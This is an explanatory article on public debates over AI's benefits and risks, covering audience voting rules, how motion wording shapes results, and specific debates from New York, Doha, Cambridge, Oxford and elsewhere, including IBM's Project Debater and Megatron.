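# Do the benefits of AI outweigh its risks? Public debates and their audience votes

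## How a public debate reaches a verdict

In a public debate on artificial intelligence (AI), invited speakers argue for and against a statement about the technology, called the motion, and an audience votes on it. The speakers for the motion are the proposition, and those against it are the opposition. Debating societies and debate programmes have held these debates since at least 2016, in places including New York, Doha, Cambridge, Oxford and Toronto, and have published the votes. Some motions directly compare AI's benefits with its harms. Others concern whether people should trust AI, or whether it is an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

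Five organisers recur in these debates. The Munk Debates have run in Toronto since 2008, funded by the Aurea Foundation and some 4,700 individual donors. Intelligence Squared US, a non-profit that began in 2006, is now called Open to Debate (Gillespie, 2023, *Why America Needs To Be 'Open to Debate'*). The former BBC correspondent Tim Sebastian started Doha Debates in 2004 on the Oxford model. Qatar Foundation, which produces Doha Debates, rebuilt it in 2018 around the majlis, a gathering where people talk through an issue to find common ground. The Oxford Union is a debating society that has hosted speakers since 1823, and its counterpart, the Cambridge Union, is about as old (Kahn, 2019, *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*).

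### Three ways to take a vote

At the Oxford Union, three or four speakers on each side take turns, and then the audience votes by leaving through a door marked "Ayes" or one marked "Noes", according to the Oxford Union's *Formal debates*. The side with more people wins. Without a count at the start, though, nobody can tell whether the speakers changed any minds or the audience already agreed with the winners.

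Intelligence Squared US has its audience vote twice. In the transcript of its 2016 AI debate in New York, published by Open to Debate, the moderator John Donvan asks the audience to press a key for, against or undecided before the speeches and again at the end. The side whose share grows more, in percentage points, wins. That change in share is the swing, and the method is the swing rule. The New York winners went from 30% to 59%, so they would also have won under majority rule. Cambridge Union's *How to host your own Debate* (2026), a guide for people who hire the Union's chamber, also describes two votes. Guests vote on arrival and again at the end by the door they leave through. The side that shifted more opinion wins, which the guide calls "a true test of persuasion rather than popularity". The guide offers advice to hosts and doesn't set rules for the Union's own debates.

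Doha Debates gives its audience a ballot with several options. In April 2019 it held a debate with four speakers, titled "Artificial Intelligence: Is it worth the risk?" King (2019) summarises their cases in *Artificial Intelligence Debate Recap*. Muthoni Wanyoike, a Kenyan data scientist, expected AI to make nations more equal, and pointed to African women farmers who had little access to financial technology before mobile phones. Dex Torricke-Barton, a former communications executive at Google and Facebook, called technology a neutral tool and complained about politicians who criticise AI without learning about it. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, replied that AI's data and algorithms already contain discrimination, and that AI would deepen inequality without public oversight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people overhyped present AI and underhyped future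 AI, which could escape human control and threaten human survival.

Viewers of the livestream then chose among four remedies. Gulf Times' *Many want say in how AI impacts their lives* reports that 48.63% wanted to demand a say in how AI shapes their lives, 31.69% wanted government leaders who understand technology, 15.85% thought people should learn to code, and the remaining 4% or so thought people should learn how AlphaGo works (the Google program that beat champions at the board game Go). None of these choices answers the question in the title, since someone who thinks AI is well worth the risk and someone who thinks it is a menace can both demand a say. Viewers could also vote throughout the debate, so there is no initial vote against which to measure a change in opinion. King describes the evening as "a conversation, not a contest", and the ballot was adequate for that purpose.

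### How one audience can produce two winners

Majority rule and the swing rule can disagree, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose everyone in the hall has an opinion and a share p supports the motion. During the debate a fraction c of each side changes its mind. The proposition loses cp of the audience and gains c(1 − p), so its support moves by

c(1 − p) − cp = c(1 − 2p).

This is negative whenever p is above one half. Suppose 200 people in an audience of 300 support the motion, and 10% of each side switch. Twenty supporters leave and ten opponents join, so support falls from 200 people (66.7%) to 190 (63.3%). Under majority rule, the proposition wins by 190 to 110. Under the swing rule, the opposition wins by gaining 3.3 points, although both sides converted the same fraction of the other side, because the opposition had twice as many people to convert. To tie, the proposition would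 have had to convert opponents at twice the rate at which it lost supporters. The 2023 Munk Debate on AI ended similarly: the opposition won, but most voters still supported the motion.

The economist Robin Hanson compiled the results of the 27 debates that Intelligence Squared had held at the time. He reported in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, that the side with less initial support almost always gained a lot, and he advised anyone with a popular position not to debate it. Drutman's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2016) found the same pattern across 119 debates. It was strongest for motions on science and technology, and much weaker for politics and economics.

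The arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, though. Counting only decided voters, Drutman found a median shift towards the winner of 15.3 points in debates on science and technology, compared with 7.6 in debates on politics. For equal switching to move an audience that starts at two to one by 15.3 points, about 46% of each side would have to change places, which is hard to believe. Two evenly matched teams would produce a swing of roughly three or four points against a popular motion, but a swing of fifteen needs some other cause. Drutman suggests that people know less about technical subjects and have fewer party cues to go by.

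There is also some evidence in the rule's favour. *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, found no obvious bias when a side began with between 20% and 50% of the vote, as most sides do. But the opposition won six of the seven debates in which the proposition started with at least 60%. Popular oppositions did not show the same disadvantage. Seven debates are very few, though the formula does predict a problem when one side starts far ahead.

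### Undecided, tactical and missing votes

Both sides can gain support during a debate if undecided voters move to each. In an example from *Winning a Debate*, the proposition rises from 40% to 45% and the opposition from 35% to 43%. The opposition wins because it gained eight points to the proposition's five, even though it still has a smaller share of the vote.

Undecided voters can also help a popular side win. Say the audience starts at 50% for, 25% against and 25% undecided, and again 10% of each camp crosses over. The crossings lower the proposition's share by 2.5 points and raise the opposition's by 2.5. If every undecided voter then picks a side, the proposition has to win them by three to two just to tie. Undecided voters sometimes decide real debates. When Intelligence Squared US debated whether Western democracy was threatening suicide, 8% of the audience crossed in each direction,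 so the crossings cancelled out, according to Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*. The undecided fell from 28% to 6%, most of them went to the proposition, and the proposition won.

Since 2012 Intelligence Squared has also recorded how individual audience members change their votes, which shows whom each side persuaded. In June 2018 its audience voted on whether safe spaces are dangerous, starting at 57% for, 25% against and 18% undecided. The proposition won over 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, compared with 26% and 33% for the opposition. But because the proposition started with more supporters, the 26% it lost to the other side made up about 15% of the whole audience, while the 44% the opposition lost made up 11%. The opposition won because it finished ten points up and the proposition finished one point down. *Winning a Debate* counts six such reversals in its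 88 debates. Judging by the fractions persuaded would also be flawed, because a side that starts with half the audience would nearly always win.

All this assumes that people report their opinions honestly, which the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), Tabarrok asks how 30% of an audience could be truly undecided on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, after years of hearing arguments about it, and then mostly make up their minds in one evening. He guesses that many "undecided" voters are lying, and that this explains the underdog's advantage better than equal switching does. His explanation also requires an assumption he doesn't state, that the smaller camp is more likely to hide its opinion. If the same proportion of each camp falsely claimed to be undecided, the split among decided voters would be the same before and after the debate.

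A tactical voter can distort the result more by first voting for the other side. A supporter of the proposition who votes "against" before the speeches and "for" afterwards adds one vote to the proposition's gain and takes one from the opposition's. In an audience of 1,000, 25 such people create a five-point margin. Before one debate at the Soho Forum, a debate series with the same voting system, the opposition proposed in a Substack post that its readers game the vote. The opposition won by 2.43 points. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, the forum's director doubts that the few who read the post affected the outcome. He thinks most people vote sincerely and that the cheats on each side tend to cancel out. He still treats any margin under five points as a dead heat, and 14 of the forum's 60 debates had margins that small.

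The Soho Forum's app also excludes anyone who votes only once, which keeps missing votes from looking like changes of opinion. Suppose 600 supporters and 400 opponents vote at the start and none of them changes their mind. If 100 supporters go home early or cannot load the voting page, the final count is 500 to 400. Without the exclusion, support would appear to fall from 60% to 55.6%, a larger swing than the one in the worked case above.

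Bryan Caplan, another economist, won a before-and-after vote on immigration but still called the mechanism deeply flawed. In *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, on Bet On It, he argues that a position nobody holds at the start cannot lose. The complaint is close enough to true to be serious, although such a position can lose if undecided voters all go to the other side.

### What winning sides do

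Intelligence Squared debates are useful to researchers because each has a transcript and a measured result. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 of them, held from September 2006 to September 2015. To find points that both sides discussed, they looked for words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. There were about ten per debate. Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' points than losers did (p < 0.01). In a debate on the prospects of millennials, for example, the opposition praised them as "digital natives", and the proposition replied that Generation X had founded the companies that made them so. The side that took up a point usually attacked it. In a sample of 50 cases, annotators found 26 in which the other side challenged the point and 7 in which it supported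 it; most of the rest did not involve a shared point.

The effect is modest. Using measures of this kind, Zhang and colleagues predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 60% for counting laughter and applause. How much each side talked did not help predict the winner.

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate what debaters talk about from how they talk. Their model classed each side's topics as strong or weak, on the assumption that some topics favour one side however well they are presented, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty. The model picked the winner in 73.7% of 118 debates, compared with 66.1% for a model that used only features of language. Strong topics made up 59.5% of the winners' topics and 54.5% of the losers'. This comparison is a little circular, because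 the model learned what counts as strong partly from who won. Better evidence comes from three human raters who judged topics from 20 debates without knowing the results. They rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong and 30.1% of the losers', though they often disagreed with one another.

When winners changed the subject, 61.4% of their shifts were also to a topic that was strong for them, compared with 53.6% for losers. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a good debater can answer the opponent's point and then move to a stronger topic.

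Speakers' attractiveness and the side they argue may also affect the verdict. Paxton and Dale (2014), in *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes*, reported from 48 debates that attractive speakers were associated with victory for the proposition but defeat for the opposition, even though only the organisers' phrasing of the motion determines which team is the proposition. The result is weaker than it looks because their statistics treat more than 6,000 speaking turns as separate observations, although there were only 48 outcomes.

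A more serious problem for the prediction studies is that the swing rule may only partly separate the effect of the conversation from the audience's prior leaning, as Hanson's and Drutman's figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues chose these debates because they believed the rule separated the two. Neither prediction study compared its model with the simple guess that the less popular side will win. Until someone makes that comparison, it is hard to say how much of a swing is due to the speakers.

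### The hall and the public

Drutman describes the Intelligence Squared audience as small, self-selected and unrepresentative. A national survey instead samples people who did not seek out the subject and have not just heard speeches about it. Verasight asked 1,000 Americans between 13 and 18 May 2026 how far they agreed or disagreed with the statement "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks," and reported the results in *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026).

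| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 8.4% |
| Agree | 27.0% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 27.2% |
| Disagree | 24.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 12.9% |

In total, 35% of Verasight's respondents agreed and 37% disagreed, a gap well inside the margin of error of 3.2 points. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken about ten weeks earlier, looks much more negative. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 34% said the benefits outweighed the costs and 57% said the reverse. The favourable shares are nearly the same, and much of the difference in the unfavourable shares may come from Verasight's middle option, which more than a quarter of its respondents chose. The two polls also differed in wording and in whom they asked.

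Under the swing rule, that difference would affect the result even if both sides were equally persuasive. If 10% of each camp switched, the share who think the benefits outweigh the risks would rise by 0.2 points in an audience that matched Verasight's respondents and by 2.3 points in one that matched NBC's.

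## How the wording of the motion shapes the vote

Debate motions vary in wording more than poll questions do, because each organiser writes its own. Intelligence Squared US put one of the oddest, "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", to an audience at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York, on 9 March 2016.

### New York, 2016: trust in a promise

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, argued for the motion with Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur and critic of Silicon Valley. According to Open to Debate's transcript, they conceded a great deal at the start. Lanier builds AI algorithms and thought it would be crazy to deny that the research had promise. He objected to the story people tell about the research, that algorithms are turning into creatures.

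The story is a problem for engineers because nobody can define "intelligent" or "conscious" well enough to measure them. People can measure only how well a machine works. If a drone kills the wrong people, Lanier argued, it makes no practical difference whether an intelligent algorithm chose badly or the drone malfunctioned. The story also hides human work. Translation software relies on examples from millions of human translators and needs new ones every day to keep up with events. If everyone pretends the software works alone, the translators lose their income even though the software still depends on them. Lanier wanted companies to pay them.

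Keen attacked the promise of AI as an ideology. He said people had once promised that the internet would bring democracy and equality, but it had created new elites instead, and that Google and a few other profit-focused companies would own AI too. He expected AI to take over much professional work, and he didn't think anyone had worked out how people would then earn a living.

Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius Satellite Radio and head of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, opened for the other side by defining the promise very ambitiously, as the replication of the human mind. She argued that people could do this without copying the brain's wiring, just as aircraft fly without copying birds. A replicated mind could serve as a "mental wheelchair" for someone with dementia, recognising relatives and forming sentences on the person's behalf. She also argued that millions of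 users would choose friendly AI and stamp out the dangerous kind, just as nobody buys stoves that explode. This is a reasonable answer to faults that buyers notice, but a weaker one to Keen's worry about who would own the product.

Her partner James Hughes, a sociologist, directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to become smarter and live longer. Hughes defined AI broadly enough to include laws, universities and banking systems, because they all codify human intelligence, and argued that distrusting AI's promise therefore meant distrusting human reason. He said AI could take over routine labour and help cure diseases, but citizens would have to fight for taxes on the rich and guaranteed health care themselves. He also argued that pessimism in democracies would not stop China or North Korea from using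 AI.

The sharpest exchanges were about work, on which the opposition was divided. Hughes thought machines would eventually do everything better than people, and welcomed the end of "wage slavery". Rothblatt expected new jobs to replace the old ones, as they had when tractors replaced farm labour. Keen told them to make up their minds. Hughes and Rothblatt both supported a guaranteed income. Lanier thought this would treat people as useless when they were still needed, and that the agency handing out the money would attract corruption.

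All four speakers largely set aside the idea of AI as an existential threat, so the audience heard very little about human extinction before voting. When Donvan, the moderator, raised Elon Musk's warning that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", Keen called a robot takeover within five or ten years absurd, though he wouldn't rule one out later. Hughes considered a catastrophe possible but remote. Lanier thought that asking whether a destructive machine was intelligent distracted from designing machines that work.

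The hall moved strongly towards Lanier and Keen. Vice, whose reporter was in the audience, also published the result of a separate online vote, which went the other way:

| Vote | Hall, before | Hall, after | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 30% | 59% | 40% (57 votes) |
| Against the motion | 41% | 30% | 60% (87 votes) |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | not reported |

### Confusion, or doubt about the promise?

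An audience member who wrote up the evening for IEET, Hughes's institute, partly blamed the motion's wording. The writer remembered people being confused by the "double negative", because supporting AI meant voting against not trusting it. Some people who opposed AI may have voted against the motion by mistake, then corrected themselves in the second vote.

The transcript makes this believable. Donvan warned the audience about the negative in the motion's wording before both votes. Between the votes, he introduced Keen's closing speech as against the motion and had to correct himself. Rothblatt began her opening speech by saying she was in favour of the motion.

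But confusion is unlikely to have changed the winner. If x points of the first "against" vote came from people who meant "for", and everyone voted correctly the second time, then the proposition's real gain was 29 − x points and the opposition's real change was x − 11. The proposition still wins unless x reaches 20, which would require nearly half of those who first voted against the motion to have pressed the wrong key. AI's supporters may also have pressed "for" when they meant to endorse AI, and those mistakes would raise the required number further.

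A smaller amount of confusion could account for much of the swing. If x was 11, the opposition really started and finished at 30%, and the proposition gained 18 points instead of 29. The IEET writer also wondered whether people had gamed the vote by deliberately choosing the wrong side first. Deliberate false votes would affect the swing in the same way as mistaken ones.

The word "promise" probably mattered more. In his closing speech, Keen told the audience that they were judging the other team's ideology, not AI itself. On that reading, someone who expected AI to do far more good than harm could still vote for the motion if they doubted that anyone would replicate a mind or abolish work. Rothblatt's definition made that easy to doubt. The word "trust" also helped the proposition, because people who have no idea what AI will do have a decent reason not to trust promises about it, and 29%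 of the audience began undecided.

Vice's reporter, for example, first voted against the motion, "in favor of the future of AI", and switched after losing confidence that AI would save the world in any meaningful way. That change of mind was about hype and leaves open whether AI is good on balance. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* also describes the evening as basically a debate about overselling. Neither account shows why the rest of the audience voted as it did.

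Online voters saw the same motion and 60% rejected it, which is a reason not to make too much of the wording. The online vote is weak evidence about anything else, because it consists of 144 votes from people who chose to take part. It doesn't even show that Lanier and Keen failed to persuade viewers at home, because Vice gives no online vote from before the debate. A proper test of the wording would have given half of the hall the motion "Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" and compared the two halves, but Intelligence Squared gave everyone the same motion.

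### Doha: questions without two sides

On 3 April 2019, Doha Debates posed a question instead of a motion, asking whether AI was worth the risk. King reports that the moderator, Ghida Fakhry, asked whether AI was a "fundamental threat to the future of humankind" or whether its benefits outweighed its risks. These are not really alternatives, as Nick Bostrom's position shows. According to Gulf Times, he expected self-driving cars and better health care in the short term, and both wonderful opportunities and existential risks in the long term. He wanted researchers to develop ways to control AI that would keep working as it became more capable.

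The other speakers would have been just as hard to sort into teams. Joy Buolamwini would presumably have joined Bostrom on the critics' side, but her examples came from the present: predictive policing that exaggerates the criminality of people of colour, and the exploitation of data from poorer countries, which she called "data colonialism". Muthoni Wanyoike, the most optimistic of the four, described tracking systems that protect elephants from poachers. When Fakhry pressed her about AI weapons and surveillance, she answered that AI had not caused today's wars, and that humans could ruin the world or preserve it.

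Dex Torricke-Barton thought that anyone who got angriest about killer robots had lost perspective, given climate change and a refugee crisis. Bostrom replied that other problems didn't make it ridiculous to discuss autonomous weapons, and that it is easier to stop countries from pursuing them before they have large arsenals. A single vote for or against AI would not have recorded this disagreement about priorities.

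After the speeches, Govinda Clayton, a conflict-resolution researcher at ETH Zurich, acted as the debate's "connector". He drew the arguments together, treating the rise of AI as inevitable and the remaining question as how soon and how widely to regulate it. In the majlis that followed, students questioned the speakers, and people in Gaza, Nairobi and Oakland joined by livestream from walk-in booths. King reports that the speakers agreed AI was coming and that the urgent task was to use its power safely.

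The online ballot rested on the same assumption. The organisers asked on the event's page, Doha Debates' *Artificial intelligence* (2019), whether anyone could "pull the brakes" on AI, but viewers could not vote to slow down or ban anything. The winning option, "Demand a say", was close to Buolamwini's call for public oversight. The runner-up, leaders who understand technology, was nearly the same as Torricke-Barton's proposal. The Peninsula's *Experts debate merits of artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes his wish for society to demand that its politicians understand technology. Viewers convinced by Bostrom had no option that matched his concern about control.

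Gulf Times writes that "most participants" chose the winning option, though it got slightly less than half the votes. The paper gives no total, but the smallest that fits its three percentages (48.63, 31.69 and 15.85) is 183 votes, divided into 89, 58, 29 and 7. Larger totals fit too, but if thousands of people had voted, a total this small would rarely match all three percentages to two decimal places. The ballot therefore probably shows which of four remedies a couple of hundred viewers preferred.

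Doha Debates returned to the subject in a town hall at Education City, as Qatar News Agency reported in *Doha Debates Discusses Ethical, Political, Social Ramifications of AI* on 31 January 2026. The question was whether humanity is ready for the intelligence explosion, a future in which machine intelligence grows rapidly and may escape human control. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, warned against letting fear paralyse innovation and wanted safeguards proportionate to the risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, doubted that people could keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and expected governance to fail as the gap widened. Nabiha Syed, executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, asked who makes the decisions about AI, who benefits and who bears the consequences.

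Doha Debates put the recording of its town hall, *Is humanity ready for the intelligence explosion?* (2026), online on 17 February with a note that the event "assumes superintelligence is possible". Someone who rejects that premise would struggle to answer the question either way. Neither the organisers' page nor the news agency mentions a vote. Amjad Atallah, the managing director of Doha Debates, sees discovering the right questions as part of the purpose. He says in *Open debate on AI key to preparing next generation* (Saleem, 2026) that people often don't recognise what they need to ask about AI because they don't know what is at stake.

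### Survival, data centres and the balance of risks

Lanier debated AI again in San Francisco on 15 May 2025, this time opposing a positively worded motion, "The Truth Will Survive Artificial Intelligence" (the wording given by Global Player's *Debate*). His partner was Nicholas Carr, who writes about the effects of the internet on the mind. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued for the motion.

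Li compared AI to fire, cars and medicine, which all do harm that people can manage, and argued that what happens to the truth is up to humans. Lanier agreed but expected humans to do badly, because a few companies own the technology and third parties pay those companies to capture users' attention. Carr said that students can now have a machine gather and synthesise information for them, so they never learn to do it. Srinivas then revealed that he had asked Perplexity to predict his opponents' arguments and supply his replies. The audience laughed, and WORLD's *Fooling ourselves* suggests that he may have lost the debate at that moment by proving Carr's point.

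The word "survive" makes this motion easy to support. Even a pessimist might vote for it, because the truth could survive even if AI flooded the world with falsehoods. The venue's advertisement, Palace of Fine Arts' *A Free Press x FIRE Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, asked a harder question: would AI bring people closer to understanding the world, or make them lose their grip on reality? The motion's wording may be one reason why 68% of the 900 people present supported it at the start, though an audience near Silicon Valley was probably friendly to technology anyway.

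The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* reports that Lanier and Carr won by changing more minds, persuading 23 percent of the audience to switch. It gives no final split, and the 23% can be read in two ways. If 23% of the whole audience left the optimists and nobody joined them, the optimists fell to 45%. If 23% of the optimists left, they fell only to about 52%. Anyone who switched the other way would raise either number. Most of the audience may well have still believed that the truth would survive. The result shows that critics of AI can win without a confusing negative in the motion, although the swing rule, which tends to favor the less popular side, helped them here.

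A debate on 9 September 2026 at Forum, a conservative policy event in Dallas, had a much looser subject. Joe Allen, the former "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir. Allen called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants", accused technology companies of taking over education and making relationships synthetic, and wanted the government to step in. Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition of growth through new technology, alongside railways and the 747, and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind some of the complaints. Allen replied that this claim rested partly on a report about 200 accounts that few people had seen.

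*AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports neither a formal motion nor a vote. The defeat in the headline is the journalist's own judgement, and without a motion it is hard to say which claim about AI was defeated. Allen also attacked Lonsdale over Palantir's surveillance technology and Lonsdale's support for Ukraine, and a listener could agree with Allen on both and still think well of AI.

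The motion at George Washington University on 3 October 2026 was much more direct: "This House believes the risks of artificial intelligence outweigh its benefits." *Debate* (2026), an announcement from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists ITIF's founder, Rob Atkinson, as speaking against the motion. Each side had two speakers, with ten minutes each, followed by ten minutes of questions from the floor and five-minute closing statements. The announcement doesn't name the other three speakers, describe their arguments or mention a vote, and no tally appears to be public.

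Even a motion this plain can favour one side. Verasight's poll tested the reverse of the Washington motion, that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Suppose these people could vote only yes or no, everyone who disagreed thinks the risks are greater, and the middle group rejects any claim that one outweighs the other. The Washington motion would then lose by 37% to 63%, which would look like a clear win for AI. The reverse motion would lose by 35% to 65%, which would look like a clear defeat for AI, even though nobody's opinion had changed. In practice the effect would be smaller, because some of the middle group would abstain or guess.

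Organisers can also favour one side by adding a qualifier to the motion. The Soho Forum (2025) held a debate in January 2025 on whether AI will provide "enormous net benefits to nearly every member of society". A voter who expects large benefits for most people, or small ones for everybody, should vote against that motion. In November the Steamboat Institute (2025) chose the motion that AI will do more harm than good "in the near term", which excludes both the cures that optimists hope for in the long term and most of the scenarios in which AI escapes human control.

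At the other extreme, the Sylvans, a British debating club, voted on 5 June 2023 on whether AI "will benefit humanity", a motion that did not mention costs. The proposer talked about early cancer detection and an 1894 newspaper article that called the bicycle a threat to women's health. The club agreed with the motion, according to The Sylvans' *Artificial intelligence debate* (2023). Later that month, most voters at the Munk Debate supported the motion that AI poses an existential threat, but the same person could consistently have voted for both motions.

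## Who speaks, and for which side: AI speakers at the Cambridge and Oxford Unions

A speaker in a formal debate doesn't have to believe the side they argue. The Cambridge Union's notice for its debate on 19 February 2026, *THB AI Should Be Allowed To Make Decisions About Human Life*, lists the philosopher Henry Shevlin as one speaker for the motion and invites students to audition for the other two places on that side. Whoever got those places knew their side before they wrote their speech, so the speech is weak evidence of what they think. At an earlier event at each Union, a machine argued both sides of the same motion, and the organisers of the Oxford event said that their machine had views of its own.

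### Cambridge, 2019: one machine opens for both sides

On 21 November 2019 the Cambridge Union debated the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. Cambridge Union's *Michaelmas Term 2019* (2019) lists the debate as a joint event with IBM Research. IBM's software, Project Debater, gave both opening speeches, and two people on each side then took over. *Project Debater APIs* (2021) describes the software as the third of IBM's "grand challenges", after the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show system Watson. In February 2019 Project Debater had drawn on 400 million articles to debate a champion debater, Harish Natarajan, in San Francisco on whether governments should subsidise preschool. Kahn reports that Natarajan narrowly won.

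In Cambridge, IBM demonstrated a different use of the software, called Speech by Crowd, which builds speeches from arguments that people send in. IBM's researchers proposed it in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) as a way for large groups to inform public decisions. Officials in Lugano, Switzerland, had recently used it to ask residents about investing in autonomous vehicles, according to *IBM computer struggles in Cambridge debate on the dangers of AI*, a CNN report carried by KVIA. IBM also hoped to sell Speech by Crowd to companies.

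In the week before the debate, people submitted more than 1,100 arguments through a website. The software classified 570 as in favour of the motion and 511 as against, and discarded others as irrelevant. Some contributors sent obscenities and racist remarks, apparently hoping to hear the machine repeat them, but none got through.

The software then ranked the arguments by quality. Kahn writes that IBM had trained it on more than 30,000 arguments that human reviewers had rated for persuasiveness. Some earlier systems compared arguments in pairs, whereas *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) describes data for scoring each argument individually. Ranking 570 arguments this way requires 570 scores, while comparing every possible pair would require 162,165 comparisons. A high score predicts that reviewers would like an argument, but doesn't show that the argument is true.

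Next, the software grouped arguments that made the same point in different words into five themes for each side. Finding good themes is hard to automate. For a later IBM study, *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), a professional debater wrote the themes by hand, up to seven for each side of a topic.

Finally, the software corrected spelling and grammar, wrote a few sentences on each theme and read the result aloud in a synthetic voice from a black pillar two metres tall. *IBM’s computer debater faces off against itself, comes out a winner* (2019), an Associated Press report on Global News, puts the processing time at about a minute. The software also chose when to use jokes, mostly from a prepared bank, and got a laugh by introducing technology as an issue close to its "artificial heart".

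The speech for the motion included the claim that AI can't make moral decisions, because it can only do what people program it to do and nobody can program it for every situation. It also covered lost jobs, disconnected societies and the abuse of control. The speech against the motion included the claims that AI would take over repetitive work, giving people more free time, and would reduce human error, with autonomous vehicles as an example.

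Noam Slonim, who led the project, admitted that the software had wrongly used an argument about bias in support of AI and had repeated itself once or twice. The mistake about bias is easy to make because "AI copies human prejudice" and "AI could correct human prejudice" share most of their words but belong on opposite sides. KVIA adds that some sentences were badly constructed and that the software didn't always argue convincingly for its assertions.

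### What the four humans argued

Sharmila Parmanand, a debate coach and doctoral student in gender studies, spoke for the motion. Cambridge Independent's *AI Speaker debates itself at Cambridge Union* (2019) reports that she warned about lost jobs and entrenched bias, and asked the audience to consider that people were developing AI in a world with "already-existing power hierarchies" and weak regulation. Before the debate, she had argued in Gates Cambridge's *Humans and robot to debate the future of AI* (2019) that the people most at risk from AI have the least political influence, so they will struggle to stop harmful uses such as predictive policing or the surveillance of dissidents.

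Her partner, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, began by saying that people communicate slowly. He estimated that he was speaking at about 2,000 bits of information a minute, compared with about 60 billion for a computer. He argued that people also leave behind so much data that machines can come to know them better than they know themselves, and that social media uses this to appeal to their quick, intuitive thinking instead of their slower reasoning. He ended with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. He said people should believe that AI will harm them, because that is the best way to prevent the harm.

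This is a good argument for caution but an odd one for the motion, because if everyone took Lawrence's advice and it worked, AI would do less harm and the motion might be false. A listener could agree with him about the dangers and still vote against the motion.

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, spoke against the motion with Natarajan. She compared the fear of AI to the fear of electricity and cars, which can also kill people. She accepted that people might manipulate AI, but thought it could be very beneficial if a wide variety of people selected its data. Natarajan answered the criticism about bias by pointing out that human decisions are full of bias too, and predicted huge benefits from making AI widely available. His reply works only where AI is less biased than the people it replaces. It also doesn't address Parmanand's point that those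 most at risk have the least power to object.

Lawrence told Kahn that he personally thought AI can do "tremendous good", but that people shouldn't ignore the potential harms. He repeated the wager in the same conversation, so he seems to have believed in being cautious about AI more than he believed the motion. Gates Cambridge adds "in the next decade" to the motion, and Lawrence spoke about the next ten years, so he could also have expected harm in the short term and good later. Parmanand's side is also a poor guide to her opinions. Before the debate, she said that a thinking machine could make a "huge" contribution by processing more information than a debater can, and that acknowledging AI's risks could help make it safe and beneficial.

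The motion lost narrowly, but reports differ on the margin. Kahn reports 52.1% against the motion in a sold-out audience of 300, while KVIA reports 51% with about 500 students present. The Cambridge Independent and Global News agree on the winner but give no figures. Both percentages could be right if about 2% of the audience abstained and only CNN included them in the total. If everyone voted, the reported figures imply a margin of 10 to 12 votes, so six or seven people changing sides would have reversed the result.

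None of these reports mentions a vote before the speeches, so the result shows that the winning side had a majority but not that anyone changed their mind. A Global News headline called the computer a winner, but the vote didn't judge the software, which had opened for both teams and so would have been on the winning side either way.

### Oxford, 2021: Megatron and its "own views"

In December 2021, the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School ended a postgraduate course on AI for business with a debate at the Oxford Union. The motion was "This house believes that AI will never be ethical". Students spoke, and the organisers also used Megatron, a language model (a program that generates text), to write a speech for each side. People read its text aloud, according to Silicon UK.

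The course's directors, Connock and Stephen, published extracts in *Will AI ever be ethical?* The speech for the motion describes AI as a tool that people use for good and bad, and that nobody is smart enough to make ethical. In this speech, the only way to escape an AI arms race is to have "no AI at all". The speech against the motion describes a clear path to a future in which AI helps create something better than the best human beings, and adds, "I've seen it first hand." Another passage, which doesn't fit either side very well, predicts that the best AI will be a conscious one inside people's brains. Connock and Stephen print it with the case for the motion, while the BBC's Jane Wakefield reports it as part of the case against.

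Neither the directors' article nor Saïd Business School's report, *The Megatron Transformer says cancel AI to protect humanity*, reports a vote, and no tally appears to be public.

Connock and Stephen wrote that after all its reading Megatron "forms its own views", and the school's report also credits it with views. The way such a model works makes this hard to accept. Given some text, called a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every next piece of a word). A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a continuation with the words w₁ to wₙ is

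P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The prompt appears in every term, so it influences every word. If the prompt is "AI will never be ethical", critical words become more likely, because people who write that sentence usually go on to criticise AI. Without "never", optimistic words become more likely. Training teaches the model to predict what people would write next, and does not require its answers to different prompts to agree. Megatron had seen nothing first hand, but people who write about technology often say that they have.

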